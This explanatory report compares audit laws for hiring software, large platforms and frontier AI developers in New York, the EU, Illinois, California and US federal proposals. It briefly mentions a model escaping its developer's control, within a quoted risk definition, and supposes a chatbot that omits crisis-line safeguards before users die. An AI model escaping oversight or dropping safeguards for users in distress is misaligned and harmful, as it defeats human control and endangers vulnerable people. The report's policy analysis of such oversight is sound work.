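New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The city enacted the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool.

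The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains that an impact ratio is the rate at which the tool selects people from one group, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their ratios, but it sets no pass mark and doesn't require them to act on a low one.

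Few employers published anything. Student investigators checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Another count found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. Researchers who tried to collect every public audit had 116 by early November 2024 and struggled to find the documents and extract information from them.

These counts don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such software, might use it in a way the law doesn't cover, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, and *Null Compliance* is named after this problem.

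An employer can easily conclude that the law doesn't apply to it. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, explains that the duties apply only when the tool plays the predominant role in a decision. An employer can therefore say that a manager makes the decision, even if the manager seldom looks beyond the ten candidates the software ranks highest.

The same freedom can distort the published results. Nearly all the audits in *Null Compliance* reported ratios above 0.8. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 get a ratio below 0.8. If 35 of those 40 decide that the law doesn't apply to them and publish nothing, the public sees 65 audits, 60 of which (92%) have ratios of 0.8 or higher, compared with 60% of all the audits. The published results as a whole would be badly misleading even if every figure were accurate.

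Auditors also had to work out what the law required. *Auditing Work*, which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, found that the law didn't clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, software vendors and employers settled these questions in practice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules specify which statistics to calculate, but not what access or evidence the auditor needs. They also don't specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring decision. An auditor who tests only the software can miss a manager who rejects most of the women the software recommends.

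### How the city enforced the law

New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". In a review of 32 companies, the responsible city agency had found one violation, while the comptroller's staff found 17 potential ones, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of the 17 may turn out to be lawful, but a few borderline cases would not explain so large a gap.

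The agency had particular trouble when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, according to a newsletter from the comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Complaints couldn't solve this problem, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain about it. The comptroller made 13 recommendations, which encourage the agency to look for violations itself, and the city promised improvements.

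The law failed mainly because employers could decide whether it applied to them, did not have to act on a bad result, and risked little by publishing nothing. None of this suggests that the auditors did their calculations badly.

### The EU's audits of large platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as "very large". These services must assess the risks they pose to society and, under Article 37, pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. The Commission can fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

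These rules avoid New York's worst mistakes, since a company can't exempt itself and has to respond to a bad result. But companies still choose their auditors, and an auditor who wants to keep a client can report a fault under "positive with comments" instead of failing the company.

A chatbot falls under this duty only if it is large enough and the Commission classifies it as a platform or a search engine. ChatGPT partly resembles a search engine because it can search the web, but a conversation about self-harm is much harder to describe as a search. An audit limited to the search function could therefore miss the safeguard that matters most to a user in distress.

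### Illinois and its yearly audits

Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first American law to require independent audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they manage catastrophic risks, but don't require audits.

The Illinois duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a developer qualifies if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Developers will find it much harder to dispute these figures than New York's employers found it to dispute who really makes a hiring decision.

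The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which includes following the developer's own published framework. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, such as whether the managers responsible for safety have enough authority. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor still has an incentive to please the developer, which decides on next year's contract.

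The Act gives auditors more access than most of the contracts that AI companies have offered. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor who reads 500 test records under a strict ban on notes would struggle to support a disputed finding, and a second auditor would struggle to check it.

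Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer keeps the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. If the developer redacted the number of days a safeguard was off, officials might have to open an investigation to find out.

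A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Brundage and colleagues guessed that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more, so the first fine might be no larger than the cost of complying. The embarrassment of being the only large developer without a report is probably a greater deterrent.

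### What the Illinois audit will not cover

The Illinois Act concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

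Suppose a chatbot omits the crisis line in thousands of conversations, and 60 of the users in those conversations die within a year. These deaths would not come from a single incident, and a missing crisis line isn't on the list. An auditor could find that the company fully complied with the Illinois Act without looking at the safeguard.

The revenue threshold also excludes small makers of companion chatbots, and many of those companies don't train large models anyway. The December 2025 letter from the attorneys general was mostly about harms and products that the Illinois audit won't cover.

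### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register with the state, and SB 813, which offers some of them a state credential. Neither law requires an AI company to have an audit.

The digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the registration scheme. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit, which examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law on AI. They may not audit a company if an interest or relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

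A legal summary on Mondaq adds that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work and must keep their reports for ten years. Each report must describe the audit's limits and whether the company followed its own safety standards. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company while working on the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, which would have protected better against an auditor who hopes to be hired.

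Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider each applicant's methods, technical staff, handling of conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. IVOs may take payment from those companies at reasonable market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example after misleading statements in an audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

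The law gives IVOs no right to enter a company or see its records. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. It need not report what it found at particular companies, so its reports might not show whether any chatbot failed.

Companies have one legal reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of it under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Fathom, which wants certified developers to get some protection from lawsuits, sponsored the bill, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. The final wording gives companies much less protection. A company that relied on its audit in court would also invite questions about what the auditor had found.

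California's definition of a covered audit is useful for everyday chatbot safety because it refers to state law in general, not only to catastrophic risk. Newsom also signed Adam's Law, which, according to TheWrap, requires safeguards for companion chatbots that children use, including protocols for suicide and self-harm. A company could hire an auditor to check its controls for complying with that law, but no such audit is compulsory, so the companies with the weakest protocols are the least likely to ask for one.

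### The executive order and the November recommendations

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must now publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and open the register of auditors by a deadline later that year. In the order, he also asked a group of experts whether California should go further, for example by placing IVOs inside AI companies.

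The panel's recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, would change the scheme from voluntary to compulsory. Random Length News reports that the state would set baseline standards and require companies to have their models independently tested throughout training, development and deployment. The state would license auditors and could withdraw a licence from one that lost its independence or lacked expertise. The panel also wants California to consider assigning auditors to companies.

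CalMatters reports that the panel would put a surcharge on the fees companies pay to auditors and use the money for a public computing service. This could work against the panel's other ideas, because a company could reduce the surcharge by buying a smaller audit. A 10% surcharge, for instance, would add $100,000 to a $1 million audit. A levy on revenue would raise the same money without making thorough audits more expensive.

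Most of these proposals would require new legislation, and all of them deal only with catastrophic risk. The panel's members argue that a system of credentialed auditors will make it easier to test for other harms later. This is plausible for the legal framework but much less so for the auditors' skills, because different kinds of harm require different skills.

### National and international commitments

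At the national level, the United States has a voluntary agreement and a bill. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the agreement, the one-page White House Accord, on 29 September 2026. An analysis on Mondaq describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator to test whether they work, and a board committee to make sure the company fixes problems. The accord isn't legally binding and doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor must test or whether anyone publishes the result.

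The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress as of August 2026, would go further. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) write in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that it would establish licensed IVOs to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Illinois auditors will mostly check whether a company follows its framework, which is easier to judge, but a company could fully comply with a weak framework. Freedman runs Fathom and Hadfield sat on California's panel, so both have promoted this approach elsewhere.

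A federal law of this kind could replace part of the Illinois scheme, because Illinois lets developers follow a federal regime instead of the corresponding state duties if the state judges that regime at least equivalent. Morrison Foerster notes that such a regime must include independent audits, so the White House Accord in its present form would be unlikely to qualify.

Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers that sign the safety chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is realistic because few evaluators exist, but it also gives companies less reason to help the field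 grow.

The table compares the main schemes that are in force or already agreed.

| Scheme | Who needs an audit | Auditor and standard | Access | Publication | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers whose hiring software plays the predominant role | Independent auditor, loosely defined; fixed bias statistics | Left to the auditor | Results made public by the employer | Civil penalties |
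| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines the Commission designates | Independent auditor; the Act's duties | All relevant data and premises | Report, with redactions | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Developers above the computing and revenue thresholds | Auditor without financial ties; the Act and the developer's framework | Everything reasonably necessary, under security rules | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
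| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Registered auditor, with an optional state credential; state law | By agreement with the company | An IVO's methods, not its findings | None for companies that have no audit |
| White House Accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | External auditor; no standard | Unspecified | Not required | None |

### Accreditation and an overseer of auditors

A register shows who is in business as an auditor but gives little evidence of their competence. For accreditation, a separate body examines an auditor's staff and methods and confirms that the auditor can do a particular kind of work. Licensing also makes it illegal to work without approval. California will have a compulsory register and a voluntary form of accreditation, and its panel has recommended licences.

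Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and a separate endorsement for each speciality. This would suit chatbot audits well, because one firm might earn an endorsement for testing security and another for judging conversations about mental health. A buyer could then see that the first firm isn't qualified to assess a chatbot's safeguards for users in crisis.

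California's AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants in good standing from some of its rules on reporting and independence, because their own profession's rules apply. If an accountant breaks the law, the state's accountancy board investigates. Unlike a new agency, the board has experience of disciplining auditors, but it may struggle to recognise a poor test of a language model.

Accreditation happens before an audit, so it can't show whether the auditor later did the work properly. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal. The board registers the firms that audit public companies, writes auditing standards that need the financial regulator's approval, inspects some finished audits, and can fine or ban firms.

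The PCAOB's inspections show that professional auditors often do inadequate work even under close supervision. In 2023, its inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, up from 40% in 2022 and 34% in 2021. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. An inadequate audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

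These figures don't show how good the audits would have been without the board, so they can't settle whether two decades of oversight have failed or whether inspections reveal faults that nobody would otherwise have found. They do show that a licence alone isn't a good reason to trust an AI auditor's opinion. The Gujarat experiment supports repeat checks more directly, though it tested them together with other changes.

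California has no comparable system of routine inspection. SB 813 doesn't require the agency to recheck finished audits, and AB 1405 lets the state investigate alleged violations, but someone has to notice them first. New York's experience is a warning against relying on complaints. If an auditor gives its report only to the company that paid for it, few people can complain about poor work.

An overseer of AI auditors would have an advantage over the PCAOB because it would have fewer audits to check. If only eight developers met the Illinois thresholds, for example, it could recheck part of every audit every year. But its inspectors would need the same rare skills as the auditors, so each one it hired would leave one fewer person to do audits. They would also need access to the companies' secrets, since they can't judge whether an auditor missed something in the logs without seeing the logs.

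### Whether audit duties have outrun the standards

A serious objection to Illinois's law is that it makes audits compulsory before auditors have agreed on how to do them. Levi and colleagues note that the law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Frontier AI auditors have no equivalent of the detailed rules that financial auditors follow under almost the same name. Even the standards for how companies should work with outside assessors are nascent, according to Brundage and colleagues.

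Some existing standards cover part of an AI audit. ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and in a SOC 2 report an accountant examines a company's controls over matters such as data security. NIST publishes a framework for managing AI risks. An auditor can use these to check whether a company assigns responsibilities, keeps records and follows up on problems. None of them specifies how often a chatbot may miss a user in danger, or how many conversations an auditor must read before giving an opinion.

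Qualified people are also scarce. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois rules to considerably limit who can qualify, because ordinary auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

New York's law had a more exact measure than any of the newer AI laws, a formula that anyone can apply, and it still achieved little. Better standards would have helped with access and definitions, but they wouldn't have made employers admit that the law covered them or act on a low ratio. So waiting for perfect standards wouldn't fix the most damaging faults in a badly designed audit law.

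An auditor can also do much of what Illinois requires with existing methods. The Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, so an auditor can compare the dates in the company's incident records with the dates of its reports. If the company has promised in its framework to assess risks before each launch, the auditor can check whether it did so every time. Judging whether the assessments were any good is much harder. An Illinois auditor could give a firm opinion on whether the company filed its reports on time and carried out its assessments, and a cautious one on the quality of the assessments, provided that the published summary keeps the two opinions separate.

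Standards can also take longer to develop when audits are optional, because developers have little reason to pay for better methods and auditors have fewer chances to learn which rules work by applying them. But the first methods required by law may be poor, and companies may defend them because they have already paid to comply. Under SB 813, California's agency must review its criteria regularly, and its working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know the systems best, but their employers would benefit from easy standards.

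An earlier draft of SB 813, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, included a state commission on AI standards and an "advanced safety standard" for companies' systems. The final law focuses on auditors' qualifications and methods. California could therefore certify auditors as competent to judge a chatbot's safety before the state has decided what counts as safe.

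Even so, Illinois could benefit from California's criteria for IVOs, which are due eight months before the first Illinois audits. Illinois requires auditors with demonstrated competence but has no accreditation scheme of its own, so a developer could choose an auditor with California's credential. SB 813 also requires the agency to accept audits done for similar requirements where it can, so a single audit might serve both states. It would still cover only the risks that the developer had to include.
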